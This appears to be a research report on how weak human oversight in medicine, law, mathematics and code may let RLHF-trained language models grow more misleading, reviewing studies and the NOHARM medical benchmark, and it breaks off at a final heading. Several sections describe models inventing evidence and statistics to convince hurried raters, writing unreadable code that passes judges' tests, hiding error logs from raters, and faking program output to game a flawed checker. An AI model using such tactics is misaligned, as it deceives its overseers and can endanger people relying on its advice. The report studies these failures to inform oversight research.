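# Language models in domains where their raters cannot check them: medicine, law, mathematics and code as tests of weak oversight

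## What weak oversight is and how expert domains can test it

A language model is a program that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from training on enormous amounts of writing. Developers then train it further on judgments of its answers, and many of those judgments come from people. Oversight is any process for separating good answers from bad ones, during that training and in later use. It is weak when the people or tools doing it often cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

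Oversight can be weak in specialized medicine, law, advanced mathematics and large software projects, where raters may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. Someone with no medical training can judge whether a paragraph about drug interactions is clear and polite, but has almost no idea whether it is true. These fields also matter to AI safety researchers because developers may one day build systems that surpass every human at most tasks, which would put everyone in that reader's position on nearly every subject. Researchers can't test that situation in advance, but expert domains are a rough stand-in because the people judging the answers already lack the knowledge to check them. If models make more errors in these domains, state more invented things as fact (fabrication), or agree more readily with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and poor checking turns out to be the cause,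 that is an early warning. If they don't, or the cause lies elsewhere, the concern has somewhat less support.

### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, breaks it into three steps. First, human raters judge outputs, typically by picking the better of two replies to a prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices. In the common pairwise version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B), and training raises that probability for whichever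 reply the rater chose. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure shifts the language model towards high-scoring replies, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Nothing in this training loop measures truth directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what score it earns in training. Only the training score changes the model. The three mostly agree when raters reliably reject wrong answers, but otherwise the training score rewards errors that raters miss. The data usually doesn't help anyone find these errors afterwards. A typical preference dataset, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), contains the prompt, the candidate replies and a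 label for the preferred one, so a cardiologist's label looks the same as one from someone guessing.

A verifier checks correctness automatically, without a human rater. It may compare an answer with a known one, use a proof checker, or use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used have 34 unit tests on average, and a solution scores 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Training on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A confident tone doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests. But unit tests catch only the errors they cover, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

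### Why people miss errors

A person can miss an error for want of knowledge, time or access to the source.

Oversight can be weak because the rater lacks knowledge. Suppose a proof applies a theorem just outside the conditions under which it holds. Every line looks normal to a mathematician from another field, and an extra afternoon with the text may not help. Knowledge here has to include skill at finding faults, since people also fail at checks that need no specialist training. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

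Too little time can weaken oversight even when a rater's expertise stays the same. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the name Victoria, whom a broker hired to work on a leading laboratory's project. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

Oversight can be weak because raters lack access to information they need. In an example described by Casper and colleagues, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two look alike in a flat image. Similarly, a physician who reads a model's summary of a hospital stay without the patient's chart can't tell whether the model left out an allergy.

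Raters may be unable to check an answer because they lack time or information, or because the task is too hard for them to judge. These causes often overlap in practice. A lawyer with a database subscription and four minutes can look up any cited case but has time to read very few. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Casper and colleagues class shortages of time and information as tractable, meaning that better-run RLHF could address them, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental. A study in which hurried doctors overlook errors is therefore mainly evidence about time pressure. It may have little bearing on a system whose work no doctor could check even with a free week.

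### What it means for a model to exceed its rater

People often say that a model "exceeds" the person supervising it, which can mean either that the model answers better than the rater would have or that it makes errors the rater cannot find. Only the second threatens oversight, and a model can answer better than its rater without making such errors.

In arithmetic, raters can sometimes check answers they could not have produced themselves. Hardly anyone can split a forty-digit number into its prime factors by hand, but anyone with a calculator that handles long numbers can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. Checking is less clear-cut in medicine. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, interviewed Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who grades model answers for pay. Chiao said that the model sometimes gives answers she would not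 have thought of, and that at other times she spots something misleading, alarmist or unsafe and rewrites it. So a model can outdo a rater on some questions while the rater still catches its errors on others. We cannot learn from her account how many errors she misses, because she would not know about them.

Oversight can also be weak when the model is no more capable than its rater. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF got barely any better at their tasks, yet people approved more of their wrong answers afterwards. A model also needs no superior ability to fabricate a reference to a journal that the rater cannot open. We can therefore learn about oversight from the fairly ordinary mistakes that models make today.

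### The natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances vary the factor of interest and researchers observe the results. Here, the factor is how well people can check a model's work. The obvious measure of this is the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts as correct. The outcomes are the rates of error, fabrication and sycophancy in the model's outputs. Tasks with a verifier serve as the comparison group, because a test or a known answer can show whether an output is correct regardless of what a rater thinks.

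If weak oversight does the damage, the same model should perform worse on tasks with a higher false-approval rate than on similarly difficult tasks with a lower one. This alone would be thin evidence, since medicine and programming also differ in other ways, such as the amount of good public text to learn from. A sharper prediction is that the gap should widen during training on ratings, so a model tested before and after RLHF should gain less, or get worse, on the tasks that raters check badly. Errors should also be concentrated where raters cannot see them. For example, a legal memo from such a model would be well organized and fluent, which any reader can judge, but its citations would fail to support the argument, which few readers check. An equally large gap in a model that was never trained on ratings would point to another cause.

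Each domain has some tasks with verifiers and some without. Mathematics has verifiers for numerical answers and for proofs in a formal language that a computer can read, but not for the prose proofs that most mathematicians write. In code, unit tests can check a single function but not whether a change will make a large codebase harder to maintain. In law, a database search can establish whether a court case exists, but it takes a lawyer to decide whether the case supports the argument. This mix is useful because comparing the checkable and uncheckable parts of one field holds far more constant than comparing medicine with code.

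Researchers cannot easily count errors that people cannot detect. A study therefore needs an answer key, the judgments it treats as true, that is better than the judgments it tests. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the key usually comes from a group of experts working without time limits, which costs too much for training at scale. This method also requires someone who knows more than the rater. That condition holds in medicine today but would fail for a system that surpassed everyone.

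### Raters, reviewers and what laboratories disclose

Raters are people whose judgments train the model, while reviewers check its outputs in use. For example, a physician who reads a model's draft reply to a patient before sending it is a reviewer. If a reviewer approves a wrong dose, one patient is at risk, but a rater's approval adds the mistake to the reward model's training data, where it can influence answers to other people. Testing the hypothesis about training therefore requires evidence on raters, but most of the published evidence concerns reviewers.

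Reviewers' failures show how hard it is for a trained person to see the errors in a field, but their miss rates may not apply to raters. A reviewer has a real patient or client, professional liability and other work waiting, while a rater may have a checklist, an hour of paid time and no patient chart. It's hard to guess which of them misses more. The same person can also fill both roles. Casper and colleagues warn that companies will take feedback from their own users to save money, and a doctor who clicks thumbs-up on a draft would then be both reviewing it and rating it.

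The early RLHF papers described their raters. In 2022, OpenAI's team chose raters partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, according to Casper and colleagues, and about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team that year did not filter raters on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, except to ban a few whose work was very poor. The team hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Its other choices suggest that it preferred people who think well about complex questions, though that is a weaker qualification than a medical licence.

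Companies have since moved towards hiring people with credentials. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports the industry's reasoning that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work in their field. This reasoning is close to the weak-oversight hypothesis, but the article reports what people in the industry believed and does not test the hypothesis. At Mercor, one of the largest brokers of such work, experts write a rubric with colleagues in their field and grade answers against it, and the grades are used in further training, as Gold describes. Errors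 that no criterion anticipates can presumably still go undetected.

Mercor's chief executive told Gold that the company hires more software engineers than any other kind of expert, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. This complicates the natural experiment, because code, the obvious comparison group, seems to get both the best automatic checks and the most expert attention. A lower error rate in code could come from either.

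The Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, says Mercor's network has over 100,000 experts, according to its chief executive. The company advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while AI trainers in general average $31. The experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then mark its answers. This probably makes their checking look better than it would on ordinary user questions, since people who invent a problem usually know its solution. Even that advantage may be shrinking. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who does this work for a rival firm, Surge AI, builds problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, and then gets an answer in half an hour.

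Credentials also don't guarantee a careful expert reading. One reason is time pressure, as with Victoria's shrinking time limit. Another is that some contractors have been caught using AI to critique the AI, according to a Mercor spokeswoman cited in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). Plenty of the work needs no specialist. Katya, a former content marketer profiled by 凤凰网, went from writing model answers to judging whether a chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone, often in conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English. On her first project, managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained what the work was for.

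The laboratories' own documents give little detail about their raters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report states that roughly 50,000 people used the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, in about 133 million exchanges. That headcount does not show how many were physicians. For the Claude 4 models, the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) quotes a mention of "data-labeling services and paid contractors". The corresponding entries in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, read "Not disclosed" for the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions to the people producing it, and their pay and location.

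The annual *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) draws on those reports to score 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score for data acquisition was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25%, OpenAI at 8% and xAI at 0%. IBM scored 100%, but none of the indicators covers what the raters know or which domain each of them rates, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing either. There is little sign of change since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* listed its training data and methods as undisclosed.

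Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a cardiologist or someone without medical training graded a given model's cardiology answers, and who does the grading has probably changed since 2022. They can observe whether a task has a verifier and measure what trained people miss when they read a model's work, but they have to infer how strong the oversight of a commercial model actually was.

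## How raters' mistakes can shape a trained model

A rater who knows no cardiology will mislabel some cardiology answers, but this doesn't necessarily make the trained model worse at cardiology. The effect depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. A tired rater's occasional misclicks favour no particular kind of answer. But if raters keep approving wrong answers because those answers cite journals and sound confident, a model can earn approval the same way.

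### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

Suppose raters compare pairs of replies and pick the worse one in a random 20% of cases. A reply that careful raters would always prefer then wins 80% of its comparisons, so a reward model with enough data will still score it higher. In general, if careful raters would choose a reply with probability P, and random mistakes reverse a share e of their choices, the reply wins with probability e + (1 − 2e)P. The gap between the two replies shrinks, but the one that was ahead stays ahead as long as e is below one half.

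Experiments partly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly swapped preferred and rejected replies in four public datasets, and reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. However, the models became less confident in their choices, with probabilities moving towards 50%. In a similar experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the average gap between the scores of good and bad replies halved once 16% of labels were wrong for one reward model, and 33% for a larger one, while the usual accuracy figure changed little. When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the scores still tended to rise with the length of the reply. A reward model may therefore end up favouring long answers in a field where raters can only guess, even if the raters' guesses don't favour them.

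Labeling errors may also do more harm in reasoning than in other subjects. In the tests for *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random labels did more damage on reasoning and difficult conversation than on safety questions. Real preference data may be noisy enough for this to matter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 4% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all public collections of human preferences. These percentages don't distinguish slips from differences of taste or from mistakes that many raters share.

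The same logic holds when a model trains directly on verdicts of "right" or "wrong". Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, define J as the rate at which a checker approves correct answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. In their simplest case, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the scores. The other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. When the team trained a small model on Python problems with artificial noise, it switched from improving to getting worse at about J = 0, as predicted.

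That prediction concerns training that continues indefinitely, but real training stops. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Tolerance varies a lot between models. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed; with clean rewards, it reached 76%. Another model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where the checker also wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs, raising the rate of random false approvals from 5% to 40% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.887. Each of these settings was run with one random seed, so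 a difference this small means little.

All of the evidence on J comes from automatic checks, because researchers can set a program's error rate exactly but not a person's. The same arithmetic applies to human raters, so if their errors were random, even quite bad oversight would do limited harm.

### Consistent false approvals give a model something to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted different kinds of errors in an automatic checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors only delayed learning. So did a rule that wrongly rejected correct answers in one format, because the model stopped using that format. Rules that wrongly approved answers did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% with an error-free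 checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

A model can put "Certainly!" in front of genuine working and lose little accuracy. But to get "python" into its answers, the model began writing code it couldn't run and inventing the output, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that got the sums wrong. A third rule approved wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was approving nearly every answer, which left the model almost nothing to learn from.

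A low error rate at the start gave no protection. If the model rarely writes "python", a checker with this flaw looks almost perfect, and J is high. Training then makes the word common, which raises the false-approval rate and lowers J. This makes it hard to predict damage from how often doctors or lawyers miss errors in a fixed set of answers, because the trained model may no longer produce answers like those.

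Not every consistent error is worth exploiting. A trigger word that worked only half the time had no such effect in the arithmetic experiments. Naturally occurring errors may also be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) concerns false approvals already present in an existing set of programming tests, rather than ones that researchers insert. In one result that Gupta and Joshi list for such leaky tests, the training score became misleading but the model got no worse. The score rose by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2.

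*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how raters' habits can make a model more sycophantic. If raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn that agreement is good. The paper proves that training then increases sycophancy when agreeable replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies the original model would produce. Raters don't have to like flattery in general for this to happen. It is enough that the reply that agrees with the user tends to look better when the user is wrong about something the rater can't check.

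Hiring more raters corrects only for random mistakes. If nine people each judge an answer wrongly 30% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if a wrong answer's confident tone persuades all nine, their majority is wrong too. The wisdom of the crowd, which Anthropic's team partly relied on in 2022, therefore helps least when all the raters lack the same knowledge.

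### When guessing beats admitting ignorance

A simple calculation shows how false approvals could produce confident fabrication. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose raters approve correct answers 90% of the time, wrong answers at a rate f, and the reply "I don't know" 50% of the time. A model that has a chance q of being right can expect approval with probability 0.9q + f(1 − q) if it answers. Answering pays when this exceeds 0.5, which rearranges to

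q > (0.5 − f) / (0.9 − f).

With careful raters who approve one wrong answer in ten (f = 0.1), the threshold is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. With lax raters who approve four in ten (f = 0.4), it is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A model with a 30% chance of being right should therefore abstain under the careful raters, who would approve its guess 34% of the time, but guess under the lax ones, who would approve it 55% of the time. Once f reaches 0.5, the model never gains by abstaining, because raters approve even an answer that is certain to be wrong at least as often as an honest "I don't know".

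Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. It then gives wrong answers to 12.5% of all questions at f = 0.1, 32% at f = 0.4, and half at f = 0.5 or above. Correct answers also rise, from 37.5% at f = 0.1 to 48% at f = 0.4, because some of the extra guesses are right. Someone who counted only correct answers would think the model at f = 0.4 was better than the one at f = 0.1.

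The model's knowledge is the same in each case. So, for equal knowledge, a model should guess more and abstain less in fields where raters check badly. Rad and colleagues' condition doesn't rule out this prediction. At f = 0.5, raters still approve right answers far more often than wrong ones (J is 0.4), and training would still push the model from wrong answers towards right ones wherever it can find them. But J compares only right and wrong answers, and leaves out not answering.

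This prediction is tentative. It depends on the model having some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, and on the reward model's scores reflecting that wrong answers pass more easily in, say, tax law than in arithmetic. If the reward model doesn't separate the two, a habit of guessing could spread to both or to neither. The result also depends on how raters treat "I don't know". If they approve it only 20% of the time, guessing always earns at least as much reward once they approve wrong answers 20% of the time (f = 0.2). A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else also favours guessing, because it never rewards abstention, even though it never approves an error. Guessing on checkable tasks therefore wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, nor would guessing on uncheckable ones prove it, particularly as pretraining and the way benchmarks are graded may also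 encourage guessing.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

The best-known attempt to observe this with human raters is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which used two tasks. In the first, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from the QuALITY dataset and argues for its choice. In the second, a model writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. The study used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both small models with 7 billion parameters.

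The team used three different scores for training. For the question task, one reward model learned from people's earlier verdicts on arguments about the passages, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. There weren't enough human verdicts to train on for programming, so the team simulated a rater. People in a pilot had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the simulated rater rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

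Then 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each and could read the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and all were paid more for correct judgments. After RLHF, the correctness of the outputs barely changed, but raters approved more of them.

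| Training score | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase either.

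Wrong answers became more convincing after RLHF. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and one argument began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the model stuck to one answer, quoted selectively and made up plausible statistics. One judge approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they avoided the crude errors that the students looked for first. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The version written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

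The run that matters most for causation is in an appendix, where the team trained the models again and rewarded only right answers or programs that passed every test. This time correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. On the question task, the explanations stayed unconvincing, so judges chose "unsure" more often. On the programming task, judges became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed training score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect, though the evidence comes from a subset of 160 questions.

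The study has limits that its authors acknowledge, and some matter particularly for expert domains. The models are tiny by today's standards. The judges were short of time and the study did not vary their expertise, so the results can't show whether their mistakes came from lack of knowledge or from haste. The programming model trained on two easy tests instead of human judgments, so that part of the study is partly an experiment on automated checks that incorrect programs can pass.

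### What a partial rerun found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they examined the study's code. They found that neither reward model on the question task was given the passage. Each scored only the question, the options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

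Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training result for the Chatbot Arena score, then fixed the setup. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose.

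Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws were part of the design, because hurried raters can't read long sources either. That seems a fair reply about the reward model. A physician grading a summary without the patient's chart is in a similar position, so the study can illustrate what training does when the judge has no access to the facts. The reply is weaker for the shortened passages. A model that can't know the answer but must pick one can only guess and make the guess sound good, however well anyone checks it. The results on the question task therefore combine the effects of weak oversight with those of the model's missing information, and their size doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF.

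The rerun also leaves questions open, because it covers only one of the three training scores and the critics didn't repeat the human study. They count a result as reward hacking, meaning a higher score through exploiting flaws in the reward, only if accuracy falls while the score rises. That excludes a model that becomes more persuasive with no change in accuracy, which is roughly what the original study reported. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that misleading behavior has appeared in products trained on user feedback.

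*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up to the original study, compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of replies with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to over 80%, but misleading language also increased. On political questions, vague wording became about 10% more common, and unverified claims and paltering (saying true things that mislead) each increased by about 4%. These results support the direction of the original finding, but the paper didn't test a version with better raters, so it can't show how much of the increase came from weak checking.

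### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what a model did. The rater looks at something such as a log file, infers what probably happened, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on that basis. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as though the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore learns the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

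The gap between the two has a simple structure. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater overrates and underrates the work. Now compare the best-looking behaviour with the truly best one, and suppose that neither is best on the other's measure. The best-looking behaviour has higher apparent value but lower true value. It must therefore come with more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This is the core of the paper's main theorem, which assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a model gains apparent value by making the rater overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a model makes the rater underestimate it less but does worse work as a result.

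"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the rater. If the installation works, the log shows a success message. If it fails and the agent has hidden the errors, the log is blank, and the rater has to decide whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Unless the rater thinks hiding is fairly likely, they will prefer a blank log to a visible error, and training will reward the agent for hiding errors. A model that drafts discharge summaries could likewise learn to leave out test results it couldn't interpret.

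Raters' suspicion can also distort training. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the agent can switch on a long, detailed log that the user would prefer not to read. A rater who assumes that no message means the agent skipped the job will mark the silent version down, so training favours the long log. In law, the equivalent might be a memo padded with authorities to show that the model did its research. The right amount of suspicion is hard for supervisors to set because it depends on how often the model hides things, which changes with training.

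Simulations of both examples closely matched the predicted switching points, but they used only a handful of possible actions and an artificial rater who follows the theory. Lang and colleagues consider that rater an optimistic assumption, since real people are less consistent. They also tried modifying the training procedure to account for what the rater can see and believes. The modified procedure found the best behaviour in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It requires knowing the rater's beliefs, but small mistakes about them do little harm as long as the ratings contain enough information.

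When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so raters who see only the log cannot express a preference between the two settings. Neither more ratings of the same kind nor a better model of the rater will help. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on a partial view with a smaller number of expensive ones from people who can see everything, or finding ways for raters to question the model about what they missed.

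## Medicine: the errors physicians miss

Doctors regularly send each other questions they can't answer, which gives researchers real cases where the person asking knows less than the person replying. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to test medical advice from language models. It also reports a randomized study in which physicians answered the same questions with and without a model's help. The 2026 revision replaced the original figures with results for newer models.

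### How NOHARM scores medical advice

The cases are electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Three physicians drew 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 and altered details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and the final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties, including cardiology and dermatology. For each case, specialists also chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This produced another 1,000 versions.

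The answer key for each case is a long list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular test or starting an antibiotic at a given dose. Eight language models generated over 17,000 such actions, both good and bad, and the team merged similar ones into 4,249. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

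| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out (omission) | Mild, moderate or severe |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

A language model matches each answer to the key, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the answer's precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of recommended actions that the experts approved, and recall is the share of approved actions that the answer included. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. If the doctor should take one severe and one mild action in a case, an answer with only the severe one has a recall of 24/25, or 96%,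 while an answer with only the mild one has a recall of 4%.

Wu and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and the best model's in 2.9%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse when the wording of a case changed in ways that should not have mattered.

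These percentages describe the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the answer as complete, not actual injuries to patients. The grader is also strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. General-purpose models scored higher when Wu and colleagues told them to be thorough, so some of the omissions come from how the models interpreted the request rather than from missing knowledge.

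The errors are mostly omissions, which fits the weak-oversight hypothesis but only weakly supports it. Human doctors also leave things out, and the benchmark doesn't compare the same model before and after training on ratings. Raters' preference for long answers might even push models to include more, although a longer answer can still omit the test the patient needs.

### Why an omission is harder to see than a false statement

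A reader can look for false statements by checking each sentence. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reader has to work out what a complete answer would contain and then compare. To check whether a treatment plan is complete, a doctor therefore has to do most of the work of writing one.

A case in *First, do NOHARM* illustrates the difference between giving wrong advice and omitting necessary advice. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion more slowly, with protective medicines. A reader who knows the guidance on such reactions can object to that advice. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. If it had left out the referral, the rest of the plan would have read just as well.

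*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI systems that write medical notes from recorded consultations. It reports that 1.47% of the sentences in notes contained invented content, and that the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions may still do more harm in total if doctors catch fewer of them, and the review concludes that they may be particularly difficult to spot.

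Human review does catch many errors. O'Kane and colleagues report that in one study of notes made by speech recognition, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces wrong words, which a reviewer can see on the page, so this result may be weak evidence of how well reviewers notice missing content.

The rubrics that AI developers now pay professionals to write make omissions easier to catch, because the grader checks each reply against a list. A rater who only picks the better of two replies has no such list and may not notice that both omit the same thing. Even the NOHARM key may have gaps, because models proposed its list of actions, and an action that none of them proposed could be missing from both the key and the answers.

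### Physicians who left out good advice

Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States for the randomized study, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references without AI for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. The same grader scored the physicians and the models against the same key.

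Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The transcripts show that this was because physicians often left appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans. On these cases, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4, even though a physician who accepts everything has a false-approval rate of 100%. Average scores therefore don't measure how well a person catches a model's errors. When most of the advice is good, a physician can lose more by leaving out good recommendations than they gain by rejecting bad ones.

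It's hard to know how many of these omissions were deliberate. A physician might have disagreed with a recommendation, skimmed past it, or thought it too obvious to write down, and a strict grader would mark all three the same way. Still, there was an earlier sign that physicians don't get the full benefit of a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone.

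If raters behave like this, training could make omissions more common. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the model could avoid wrong rejections by changing its format. In medicine, avoiding them may require changing the advice itself. Suppose raters repeatedly mark down replies for recommending a follow-up test they consider excessive. The model can satisfy them by leaving out the recommendation, which makes the answer worse if the patient needed the test.

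### Physicians who followed bad advice

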